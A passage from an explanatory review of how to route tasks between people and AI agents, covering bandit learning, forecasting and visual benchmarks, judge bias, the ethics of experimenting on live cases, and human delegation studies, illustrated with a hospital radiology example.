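Limited time has a similar effect. If the senior can read only 30% of cases, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.12 − 0.03) = 0.019, the gain over random assignment found earlier. But if the senior's lead were 0.057 on every case, the same average, routing would gain nothing. When one agent is dominant, routing can therefore help only if that agent's lead varies from case to case. Bhatt and colleagues add that when a quota makes the dominant agent unavailable, the remaining agents may still have different strengths.

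The profile can also differ from person to person. In a pilot for their user study, Bhatt and colleagues found that people averaged 80% on elementary mathematics, 55% at high-school level and 44% at college level. Llama-3-70B, an older language model, scored 62%, 44% and 51%. If the three levels are equally common, sending only college questions to the model would add 2.3 points to the average person's score. Some participants did about as well as the model or better at every level, so they had little to gain from routing.

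### Joint decisions are a different test

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known study of combining people and AI. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems are now several generations old. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g (the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation), and −0.27 on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, which include most prediction tasks.

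These results are weak evidence about routing because in more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Even if the two had complementary strengths, the person could lose accuracy by overruling the AI when it was right. Suppose the hospital's radiologist saw every AI diagnosis and, whenever they disagreed, tossed a coin to decide whose to use. Accuracy would be 0.865, below the radiologist's own 0.885, although the same two agents could reach 0.92 with perfect routing.

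Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI against whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They suggest that people who are more accurate than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. In one set of experiments they cite, people classifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%. If this pattern still holds, joint decisions should more often be less accurate than the AI alone as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

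Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, which is much closer to routing. The average gain over the better of the two alone was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Older experiments therefore don't settle whether people and AI differ enough for routing to help. Newer comparisons of people's and AI's results on the same tasks are more informative.

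### When average scores are nearly equal

Forecasting is well suited to such comparisons because people and AI systems answer the same questions and the outcomes later become known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between ten professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' team beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 1.22 times as much probability as the bots did.

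The bots nearly tied only when good ones were chosen. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate set of forecasts, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records.

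If two agents' true averages are equal, neither can be at least as good as the other on every kind of task and better on some, because its average would then be higher. Either they perform equally well on every kind of task, or each is better on some kinds. We can't tell which from the averages, and a near tie in a small sample doesn't prove that the true averages are equal.

Wu and colleagues tested two tumour classifiers, neither of which was better on every kind of image. Routing between them in equal shares produced fewer errors than either made alone. A benchmark router that learned the classifiers' expertise from the same images it then assigned had an error rate of 16%, sending about half of the images to each. This figure is optimistic because the test images were reused, and the routers that learned during operation had an error rate of about 23%.

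Scores on single questions don't reveal the profile either. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring tournament, where the professionals led by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions. The reported confidence interval implies that the difference on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points, but much of that could be luck. Suppose an event has a 65% chance of happening, and one team says 60% and the other 70%. The second team wins by 15 points if the event happens and loses by 29 if it doesn't, so the teams tie on average and a router would gain nothing by choosing between them.

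A lead helps a router if the router can predict it from the question. In the spring tournament, the bots led the professionals by 3.5 points on the 21 questions that asked for a number on a continuous scale, but trailed by 2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5 on the nine multiple-choice ones. If those leads were real, giving the bots the 21 numerical questions and the professionals the rest would score about 0.7 points more per question than giving the professionals all 99. Wilson cautions that the samples are too small to give this much weight. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed on all three types, so routing by type would have had no benefit except saving the professionals' time.

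Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that AI forecasts differ from superforecasters' in another way, by following market prices even when the market overreacts to news. It describes a question about the US Federal Reserve on which superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. One question can't establish a pattern, and Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But a router could easily test the claim by checking whether people do better than AI on questions where a market price has just jumped.

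Cost also matters more when accuracy is nearly equal. The professionals had three days for each spring question, while the bots had an hour and a half. A forecasting firm with bots this good would need to find questions on which people are substantially more accurate to justify paying for their time.

### Where people and AI see differently

Visual perception is currently the clearest candidate for an area where people outperform AI agents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

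The possible gain from routing these questions is small, though. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, so even a person who never made a mistake could add at most four points. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, which probably makes failures more common than in ordinary use. The five best models averaged 86% when they had to be right on every try at every close variant of a question. But each model succeeded at least once in every group of variants, so a router could not have found a group that these models always failed and sent only that group to people.

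Routing has more room to help on harder visual tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which divides perception into 21 abilities, GPT-6 Astra was the outright leader in 11, Qwen-3.8-Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two. A router could use these differences, although some of the narrower leads may be due to chance. Before the benchmark included GPT-6 Astra, the eight models it covered all failed the same 16% of items in all three runs. Routing among those models could not have solved these items, so any improvement on them had to come from people or a new model.

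*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that on 387 visual tasks, models often misidentified an object or person, misjudged a size or distance, or mistook overlap in a picture for alignment in space. Errors in reasoning about viewpoint were far less common. Letting the models work in many steps as agents cut misidentifications by 19% but overlap errors by only 1%. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, took a median of 81 steps for wrong answers and 67 for right ones. That difference could help a router decide when to pass a task on, but only after the AI has tried it.

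People also have visual weaknesses. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared three current models with 256 people on ten types of visual illusion. The models were rarely fooled, and their answers correlated only weakly (0.10–0.30) with which images misled people. When the study asked the models to estimate how people would answer, the correlations rose to 0.66–0.76. A router might therefore be able to use a model to estimate which images people are likely to get wrong before assigning the images.

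On illusions, however, the AI is close to being a dominant agent, and sending it every image would work nearly as well as routing. The people also had to answer quickly, which may have made them easier to fool. The illusions were pictures known to mislead people, whereas Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a model had answered wrongly. The two tests show that people and AI can each be better than the other at some visual tasks. They don't show how common those tasks are in ordinary work, and the disagreement formula depends on those frequencies as well as the gaps. The hospital would have to estimate both from a sample of its own scans that the AI and the radiologist have each read.

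## What feedback the router receives and how much it must experiment

When agents differ enough for routing to help, the router still has to learn how they differ. Results from two sets of experiments in 2026 seem to conflict on whether this requires deliberate exploration. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a greedy router did about as well as Thompson sampling. In Saketos and colleagues' tests, a greedy version of their algorithm had 8 to 56 times the regret of KL-PBD+ after 100,000 queries, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of queries.

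The two routers receive different feedback after a bad guess. In Wu and colleagues' system, every agent must receive a set share of the tasks, and each result arrives immediately. In the introduction's example of an unlucky start, an ordinary greedy router stopped sending rare cases to the radiologist because its estimates were 0.500 for the radiologist and 0.583 for the AI. With virtual queues, a penalty of η = 0.5 and a 20% share for the radiologist, each case the AI takes lowers the AI's score by 0.1. If more rare cases follow, the radiologist gets one after the AI has handled one or two. Even if the router's estimates had the AI always right and the radiologist always wrong, it would return to the radiologist after about ten cases.

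This protection comes from the quotas. If the AI has no queue, as suggested earlier, the radiologist's 20% becomes a maximum. The penalty for choosing the AI never rises, and nothing forces the router to try the radiologist again, so a hospital that chooses this design needs some deliberate exploration. Even when quotas guarantee an agent some tasks, they don't guarantee it tasks of every kind.

### How a router stops learning

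Saketos and colleagues' router has no quotas, and it gets no feedback on the AI answers it accepts. Suppose the hospital's AI answers every case that the router doesn't refer to the radiologist, and only referred cases get a biopsy. The radiologist is right on 85% of rare cases. If a reading costs 10% of the value of a correct diagnosis, the router should accept the AI's answers on rare cases only where the AI's accuracy is above 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. The AI is right on 60% of rare cases, so the router should refer all of them to the radiologist.

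The router refers the first four rare cases and then compares the AI's record with the threshold. The AI's observed accuracy reaches 75% if it gets at least three of them right, which has probability

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.346 + 0.130 = 0.475.

A greedy router that breaks ties in favor of acceptance then stops referring rare cases. It receives no more biopsy results, so its estimate never changes, and it makes about 250 more wrong diagnoses per thousand rare cases than the radiologist would.

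An AI that fails this first check can still pass a later one after a few lucky answers. A longer trial period reduces both risks:

| Cases reviewed before the first check | Chance the AI passes at once | Chance it ever passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.126 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.035 | 0.05 |

With bandit feedback, the router would go back to the radiologist after 20 more cases, when the AI would have been right on about 15 of 24.

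Saketos and colleagues' greedy runs show the same pattern. Runs that sent fewer queries to review had higher regret, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95 across nine combinations of model and question set. In one combination, the greedy rule's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, so a developer who tested it once could easily have concluded that it worked. KL-PBD's lower bound avoids this failure, and so would random audits, which review some cases regardless of the estimate.

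Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give a general test for when greedy choice gets stuck. They look for a "decoy", a possible set of accuracies in which the worse agent would be the best and which that agent's own results can't rule out. Suppose that on rare cases the radiologist's accuracy is 0.85 and the AI's is 0.60. If the router sends every rare case to the AI, it learns the AI's accuracy but can't rule out a decoy in which the radiologist's accuracy is 0.50. If the hospital already knew that the two accuracies added up to 1.45, there would be no decoy, because learning one would reveal the other.

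When the list of possible accuracies is finite, they prove that greedy choice has some chance of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists, and has at most logarithmic regret if none does. Greedy choice can also succeed when accuracy is a linear function of the case's features and the cases vary enough, because results on one kind of case then help the router estimate accuracy on others. It nearly always fails if the router assumes only that similar cases have similar accuracies. A hospital that keeps a separate tally for each kind of case therefore needs to explore more than one that fits a logistic model.

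### Buying judgements

Some routers get feedback only when somebody pays for it. Most chatbot users never grade the answers, so a company that wants to know whether an answer was good has to ask a person or a stronger model. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that sends T prompts to K language models and can get only m judgements.

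The router doesn't have to spend a judgement on the latest answer. It can pick any stored answer that nobody has graded yet. The model of expertise is linear, so agent a's expected reward on prompt x is θ_a · x. For each agent the router keeps a matrix V_a, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ whenever the router buys a judgement on that agent's answer to x. Each time an agent has answered another T/m prompts, the router buys one judgement, on whichever of the agent's ungraded answers has the highest value of

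xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x.

This measures how uncertain the router is about the agent's reward on that prompt. Suppose the hospital codes a routine case as (1, 0) and a rare one as (0, 1), starts V as the identity matrix, and has graded nine of the radiologist's routine readings and one rare reading. The uncertainty is 1/10 for routine cases and 1/2 for rare ones, so the next reading graded should be of a rare case from the archive. A router that always graded the latest case would grade a routine one 70% of the time. In the worst case, the prompts that arrive at grading time are unlike all the others, and a router that can't grade earlier prompts never learns about the rest.

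Between judgements, the router chooses agents by an upper-confidence-bound rule. With d features, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows at most as

d T √(K/m).

If each judgement covers every model's answer to the prompt, instead of only the chosen model's, the bound is dT/√m. Wei and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than T√(d/m) in that case, apart from constants, so a better algorithm could lower the bound by at most a factor of √d. Halving the bound takes four times as many judgements. If the number of judgements is fixed, the bound grows in proportion to T, so a company that buys 1,000 judgements at the start can't expect its losses per prompt to keep shrinking.

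The main test used six models, all now obsolete, and Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4. None of the models was the best on more than a third of the prompts. The table gives regret over 60,000 prompts.

| Judgements bought | One answer graded, looks back | One answer graded, latest only | All six graded, looks back | All six graded, latest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 673 | 632 |
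| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 214 | 219 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 2,538 | 128 | 129 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 74 | 76 |

When each judgement covered one model's answer, looking back at 5,000 old answers worked better than grading 10,000 new ones. When each judgement covered the answers of all six models, looking back made no clear difference, although Wei and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. Grading all six models on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 grades, and it produced less than a third of the regret that 5,000 single-answer grades did. This somewhat supports having several agents handle the same cases, as in the paired readings described earlier, though the extra answers also cost money.

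The test setup favoured the method. The implementation derives each model's quality from a linear fit to GPT-4's choices of the best answer, so the linear assumption holds by construction. It also assumes the judge is always right on average.

### Asking a person instead of taking a risk

Exploration is most worrying when a bad choice could do serious harm. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) has a person make the choices the learner is uncertain about. The learner picks among actions, such as treatments, and keeps a range of plausible rewards for each one. It finds the action whose range has the highest upper bound. If that range is at least Δ wide, a person decides. Otherwise the learner acts alone.

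This rule limits the harm from any single action. If the ranges contain the true rewards, the best action's true reward is at most the highest upper bound, and the chosen action's true reward is at least its own lower bound. Acting alone therefore loses less than Δ in reward compared with the best action.

The number of questions grows at most as d² log T / Δ², so halving Δ can quadruple the number of questions the person must answer. The questions become less frequent over time because the learner uses the person's choices as evidence about rewards. It assumes that a person picks action a with probability proportional to e^(α f(x,a)), where f(x,a) is the expected reward and a higher α means a more reliable person. If two treatments work for 90% and 50% of patients, someone with α = 5 picks the better one 88% of the time. The learner can therefore improve even if it never observes what happened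 to the patient after a doctor took over.

The person's mistakes can make the arrangement worse than having no person at all. Su and colleagues guarantee that its regret is no worse than that of LinUCB, a standard learner that never asks, only if the person's average loss is at most of the order of d/√T. Ignoring constants, that is 0.05 for d = 5 features and T = 10,000 cases. In a simulation with α = 1, where the person would pick the better of those two treatments only 60% of the time, both versions that learned from the person's choices earned less in total than LinUCB, though they avoided its worst early actions. A third version, in which the person correctly predicted the reward of every action, beat LinUCB.

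Asking a person worked better than LinUCB on data from a robot that picks up food and on two medical datasets. But in the medical tests the simulated person always gave the right label, and LinUCB's linear reward model fitted the data badly. The threshold there was 0.625, which lets the learner take an action whose chance of being right is up to 62.5 percentage points below the best action's. Lowering it to 0.10 would raise the limit on questions about 39-fold. Results also fluctuated for a while after the learner stopped asking.

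A hospital that used this method would rely on radiologist time, its scarcest resource, to protect patients. It would also have to decide for which scans the radiologist is the safer choice. On routine scans the AI is more accurate, so asking the radiologist instead lowers the patient's chance of a correct diagnosis by 0.05.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on live cases?

In the introduction's example, Thompson sampling gives a rare case to the AI with probability 0.26. When it does, that patient's chance of a correct diagnosis falls by 0.25, and what the router learns can only help later patients. Slivkins and colleagues list this possible unfairness among the practical problems with exploration. Yet according to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), bandit problems began as an attempt to design "ethical" medical trials that would produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

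Doctors have long had this argument about trials. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that the usual defence of randomising patients is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Adaptive trials are harder to defend this way because they assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better so far. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* points out that some patients still get the treatment that now looks worse, though less often. Begg calls such designs "explicitly unethical".

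Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that equipoise has never required experts to be evenly split. If 40% of experts favour a treatment, and it is ethical for them to give it to their own patients, it can't be unethical for a trial to give patients some chance of receiving it.

This reply works well for agents that a reasonable share of doctors would already accept. It would justify testing the AI on routine scans even if most radiologists were sceptical. It is much weaker for rare scans once the AI's poor record is clear, and it can't justify random diagnoses like those in Dang and colleagues' algorithm. The router's probability of 0.26, calculated from 15 cases, is also not the same as the considered view of a quarter of experts.

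Consent is a separate problem. Trial patients normally agree to take part, but people whose cases go through a router may not know it exists. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its own scandals.

One answer is that people may judge experiments too harshly. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes what Meyer and colleagues call the "A/B illusion": people object to a randomised comparison of two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone. If the hospital may send all its routine scans to the AI, or all of them to the radiologist, it is hard to see why sending half to each for a month would be worse. Refusing to experiment also harms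 people, such as patients whose scans are assigned by a router that stopped learning after four cases.

Whether the objection holds also depends on the kind of feedback. When only human review reveals the correct answer, exploring means sending more cases to a person. A radiologist reads a rare scan better than the AI does, so this exploration benefits the patient but takes more of the radiologist's time.

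For AI agents, a hospital can often avoid the problem by running the system on live cases with its answers hidden from clinicians. *The silent trial* describes such a test of a model that detects kidney obstruction in infants. The model's AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases. The developers traced the failure to differences in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used the same approach to assess chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service.

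With silent running, the router can score the AI on every case whose outcome it learns, without changing anyone's care. This doesn't work for the radiologist once the AI has taken over the routine scans, because a silent reading takes the radiologist as long as an ordinary one. Silent running may also withhold a warning that would have helped a patient. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this as a problem for equipoise and consent, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that silent evaluation in healthcare still has no formal guidance.

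### When the truth is disputed, late or missing

Most of these methods treat every result they receive as correct, as does the moderation model in Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). But moderators can disagree about whether a post is hateful, and no later event shows who was right.

Random mistakes in the labels mainly slow the router down. With two possible answers and a label that is wrong with probability ε, whichever agent answered, an agent with accuracy μ appears to have accuracy

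ε + (1 − 2ε)μ.

The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. If 10% of labels are wrong, the hospital's routine gap of 0.05 appears as 0.04. Each agent's results also become more variable, so the router needs about three times as many cases to detect the gap. Any fixed accuracy threshold must also change, because a true accuracy of 0.75 appears as 0.70.

Mistakes that favour one agent are more serious, because additional data only makes the router more confident in the wrong ranking. Model judges make such mistakes. *Metric Match* (2026) lists biases towards answers in a certain position, towards long answers and towards the judge's own output. Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The AI that is right on 60% of rare cases then appears to be right on

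0.95 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.77.

That is above the threshold of 0.75, so the router would trust the AI however many cases it explored.

If people check some of the judge's verdicts, the hospital can estimate the two approval rates and reverse the calculation: (0.77 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small set of human labels corrects a large set of cheap verdicts. However, the correction magnifies random error. Even if the approval rates were known exactly, this judge would have to grade about 3.6 times as many answers to match the precision of true labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that corrected verdicts can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

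A router compares agents separately on each kind of task, which demands more of a judge than estimating an average score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, since the judge's errors may differ between them. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of cases, and the judge approves 95% of right answers from either, but 40% of wrong answers from the first and 20% from the second. The first model would appear to be 6 points better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's uneven accuracy across tasks can also bias the results or make them unstable, so the hospital would need separate human checks for rare and routine cases.

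Late outcomes are a problem even when they are reliable. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need much longer follow-up than tests on websites. If it takes a year to discover a missed tumour and the hospital reads 100 scans a day, the router will assign 36,500 scans before it has all the outcomes for the first day's scans. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests using an earlier outcome that correlates with the one that matters. In acute care, that might be whether the patient needed intensive care.

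The earlier outcome can favour one agent, however. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumour, and a biopsy soon follows every scan that an agent flags:

| Per 1,000 scans | False alarms, known within weeks | Missed tumours, known after a year | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that flags few scans | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Agent that flags more | 36 | 5 | 41 |

For the first year, the agent that misses six times as many tumours as the other has half as many known errors. A router that counted every cleared scan as correct would send most scans to that agent.

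Some outcomes are never observed, perhaps because the patient moves away or a platform removes the post. If the answer given affects which outcomes are missing, trying each agent more often doesn't help, because the same kinds of error stay hidden. The hospital would have to look for those errors directly, for instance by giving a random sample of cleared scans a second reading or an early follow-up.

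## Whether people or an algorithm should choose the agent

An algorithm usually makes the assignment in the methods described so far, but in many workplaces people decide for themselves when to hand a case over. They often have information that a router lacks. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give the example, in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. People also have some sense of how sure they are and know which colleague to ask. Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues (2012) note in *Task Routing for Prediction Tasks* that an organisation that assigns tasks centrally may not know who has the right expertise, and that people left to choose may not know which tasks suit them best.

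The value of free choice depends on how well people can tell when they are likely to be right. Suppose the radiologist looks at every routine scan, keeps the 80% she feels sure about and hands the rest to the AI, which is right 95% of the time regardless of which scans it gets. If she is right on 97% of the scans she keeps, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.966, slightly better than the AI alone. If her certainty is unrelated to her accuracy, she is right on 90% of the scans she keeps, and overall accuracy is 0.91.

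### A test with mathematics questions

Bhatt and colleagues tested free choice with crowd workers who each answered 60 multiple-choice mathematics questions, 20 at each of three levels. Twenty people worked alone in the pilot described earlier. Three more groups of 20 could hand any question to an AI or to a simulated person whose accuracy matched the pilot group's average. (The paper's total of 80 participants seems to include the pilot.) One group chose freely. Another could follow or ignore suggestions based on the agents' accuracies and the participant's own results so far. The last group also saw suggestions, but anyone who got a question wrong alone had to hand over the next one at that level.

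In the main experiment, participants had to accept the agent's answer once they handed a question over. In a second version, they could override it.

| Condition | Accuracy, agent's answer final | Average minutes | Accuracy, override allowed | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents (pilot) | 59.3% | 62 | – | – |
| Free choice | 58.1% | 50 | 61.6% | 44 |
| Suggestions | 61.4% | 42 | 61.5% | 38 |
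| Forced handover after an error | 65.2% | 35 | 66.3% | 63 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that people choose badly when they have several agents and no guidance. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this. Free choice scored only 1.2 points below working alone, and the reported standard errors are 3 to 4 points. When participants could override the agents, free choice did as well as suggestions. Only forced handover stands out. In the main experiment it beat free choice by 7 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference. (The reported errors may be too large, because they appear to average the errors for the three levels.)

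The scoring also gave participants little reason to hand questions over. Each right answer earned 10 points, but participants lost 3 points for using the AI and 7 for using the simulated person, whether or not the answer was right. The next table gives the expected points per question at the average accuracies.

| Level | Answering alone | AI | Simulated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 8.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
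| High school | 5.5 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| College | 4.4 | 2.1 | −2.6 |

An average participant who wanted points should have answered the questions at every level themselves. Even a blind guess among four answers earns 2.5 points on average, more than the AI's answer earns on high-school or college questions. Handing over a question earns more points only when it is an elementary question that the participant has less than a 32% chance of getting right. A participant who sent college questions to the AI was therefore likely to gain accuracy and lose points. The suggestions also seem not to account for the fees. One example screen shows a suggestion to hand an elementary question to the simulated person, although the AI's answer would earn more points on average.

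So the study can't show how well people would choose if they were rewarded only for accuracy. People who handed questions over may have misjudged the fees, or they may have cared more about finishing quickly. One participant wrote that solving the questions would take time, so "I just end up using the AI or human".

At all three levels, forced handover scored higher than any agent's average, so it beat sending every question at a level to the best agent for that level. One possible reason is that the rule makes weak participants hand over more questions. A participant who is right with probability p and hands over only when forced will hand over a fraction (1 − p)/(2 − p) of questions, which is a third if p is 0.50 and 5% if p is 0.95. The rule also penalizes errors, since a participant who loses the right to answer the next elementary question loses about 5 points even if they pick the AI.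 Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the rule made people more alert. The completion times are inconclusive, because the forced group was the fastest when the agent's answer was final and the slowest when participants could override it.

### Who delegates better, people or the AI?

An earlier set of experiments rewarded accuracy directly. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), a working paper for an article published in 2022, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each. Participants knew the AI's overall accuracy and could hand photographs over to it for free. They earned 5 cents for every right answer, whether they or the AI gave it.

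| Who classified the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate images to the AI did worse than if they had delegated all of them. When the AI delegated, it passed an image to a person if its own confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Of 146 pairings of the AI with a person, only three did worse than the AI by itself.

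A second experiment investigated why people delegated badly. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. When Fügener and colleagues advised one group to delegate every image rated below 4, it delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in a group without advice. This is evidence against a general reluctance to use the AI. But accuracy was only 76.7% with the advice, compared with 74.8% without it, and enforcing the rule automatically gave 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. On images that fewer than 70% of people got right, certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty, so people could recognize easy images but couldn't tell which hard ones they would get wrong. Showing another group the right answer and the AI's answer after each image didn't help either.

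These results favour letting the AI choose, with two reservations. First, the AI was well calibrated on these photographs, with an average confidence of 0.769 and an accuracy of 0.77, but other AI systems, such as the language models that Saketos and colleagues tested on medical questions, are overconfident. Second, Fügener and colleagues calculated the 87% afterwards, from people who had classified all 100 images, so nobody worked only on the images that the AI found hard.

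Newer experiments on delegation are scarce, and *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes full delegation to AI agents as relatively new in research on human-AI teams. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they were more confident that the AI would be right. The effect was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated often. Better information about the AI might therefore change how much people delegate, but it wouldn't fix the poor self-knowledge that Fügener and colleagues found.

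If people choose the agent, a developer may need a different AI. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) explains that the most accurate AI doesn't always make the best team, because the result depends on which cases the user hands over. Suppose the radiologist hands over all the routine scans and keeps the rare ones. A new AI that is right on 92% of routine scans and 80% of rare ones has an overall accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 84.5% for the current AI. But it would lower the team's accuracy from 92% to 89.9%, because the radiologist never uses it on the rare scans, where it has improved.

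### Choosing the help and leaving the decision to the person

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, presented in 2025, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues instead divide the choice between an algorithm and a person. Their system, Modiste, decides what help the person sees with each task, such as an AI's prediction, other people's views or nothing, and the person always gives the final answer.

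Modiste treats the forms of help as the options in a contextual bandit problem. For person h and task x, it estimates the chance of a wrong answer with each form of help A, written r_A(x; h). It usually picks the form with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more about it. One version assumes that the chance of a wrong answer is a linear function of the task's features. The other averages the person's errors on similar earlier tasks. Modiste starts with no information about the person and updates its estimates after every answer, so it needs immediate feedback. It also has to learn from few answers, because the experiments allowed only 100 images or 60 questions per person.

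The image test had 30 participants, five for each of six ways of choosing the help. The experimenters corrupted some of the pictures so that the AI helped with some animals and other people's views helped with others. Over the last ten images, the nearest-neighbour version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative, including a single policy learned from other people.

The other test used exam questions in four subjects, with 50 participants and an older language model as the only help. Both versions of Modiste beat working alone, but neither did better on average than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better with the model. Modiste learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from some participants who were good at the subject. As with routing between agents, tailoring the choice to each person helped most when the experimenters had built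 in large differences.

### Paying people to pass tasks on well

In Zhang and colleagues' task-routing method, a forecasting question, such as whether it will snow in Boston next Tuesday, goes from person to person. Each person updates the probability and, since there is no central router, chooses who gets the question next, until a fixed number of people have contributed.

The payments reward both steps. Once the outcome is known, every forecast gets a score. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of q scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, so a forecaster's expected score is highest for an honest answer. Person i then earns

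(1 − α) s_i + α s_(i+k) − s_(i−1),

where s_i is the score of that person's forecast, s_(i−1) is the previous person's, and s_(i+k) is the score k people later. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the payment depends on passing the question to someone useful.

Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, the first person raises it to 0.6, the next raises it to 0.8, and it snows. The three scores are 0.75, 0.84 and 0.96. With α = 0.5 and k = 1, the first person earns 0.42 + 0.48 − 0.75 = 0.15. They would have earned only 0.09 if they had passed the question to someone who left the forecast at 0.6. If the next person raises the forecast to 0.8 and it doesn't snow, the first person loses 0.25.

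If everyone can reach everyone else and knows how well informed they are, setting k = 1 is enough to make people, in equilibrium, report honestly and pass the question to the best-informed person who hasn't had it yet. In a real organisation, that person may have nobody useful to pass it to. Finding the best route through a network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. Paying everyone according to the final forecast gives them a reason to look for the best route, but they would need to know the whole network to find it.

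Zhang and colleagues solve this by alternating the payments. The first person's payment depends partly on the score two steps later, the second person's on the score one step later, and the pattern repeats. So each person needs to know only about colleagues and their colleagues' colleagues. In one typical simulated network of 100 people, a tenth of them experts, this rule collected 226 pieces of information in ten steps. The k = 1 rule collected 181, and choosing people at random would collect at most 55. When expertise was spread more evenly, the two payment rules collected almost the same amount, 86 and 85 pieces.

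The study didn't test the method with real people, and the method relies on demanding assumptions. Each person's information must be independent of everyone else's, given the outcome, and people must not mind the work or the risk of losing money. It also takes ten people's time to answer one question. The method could still suit a forecasting firm that has a few important questions and specialists whom only their colleagues know about. It doesn't suit a hospital with a thousand scans to read, although the hospital could use radiologists' knowledge of who is good at what to inform a central router's starting estimates.

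### Do people stay as measured?

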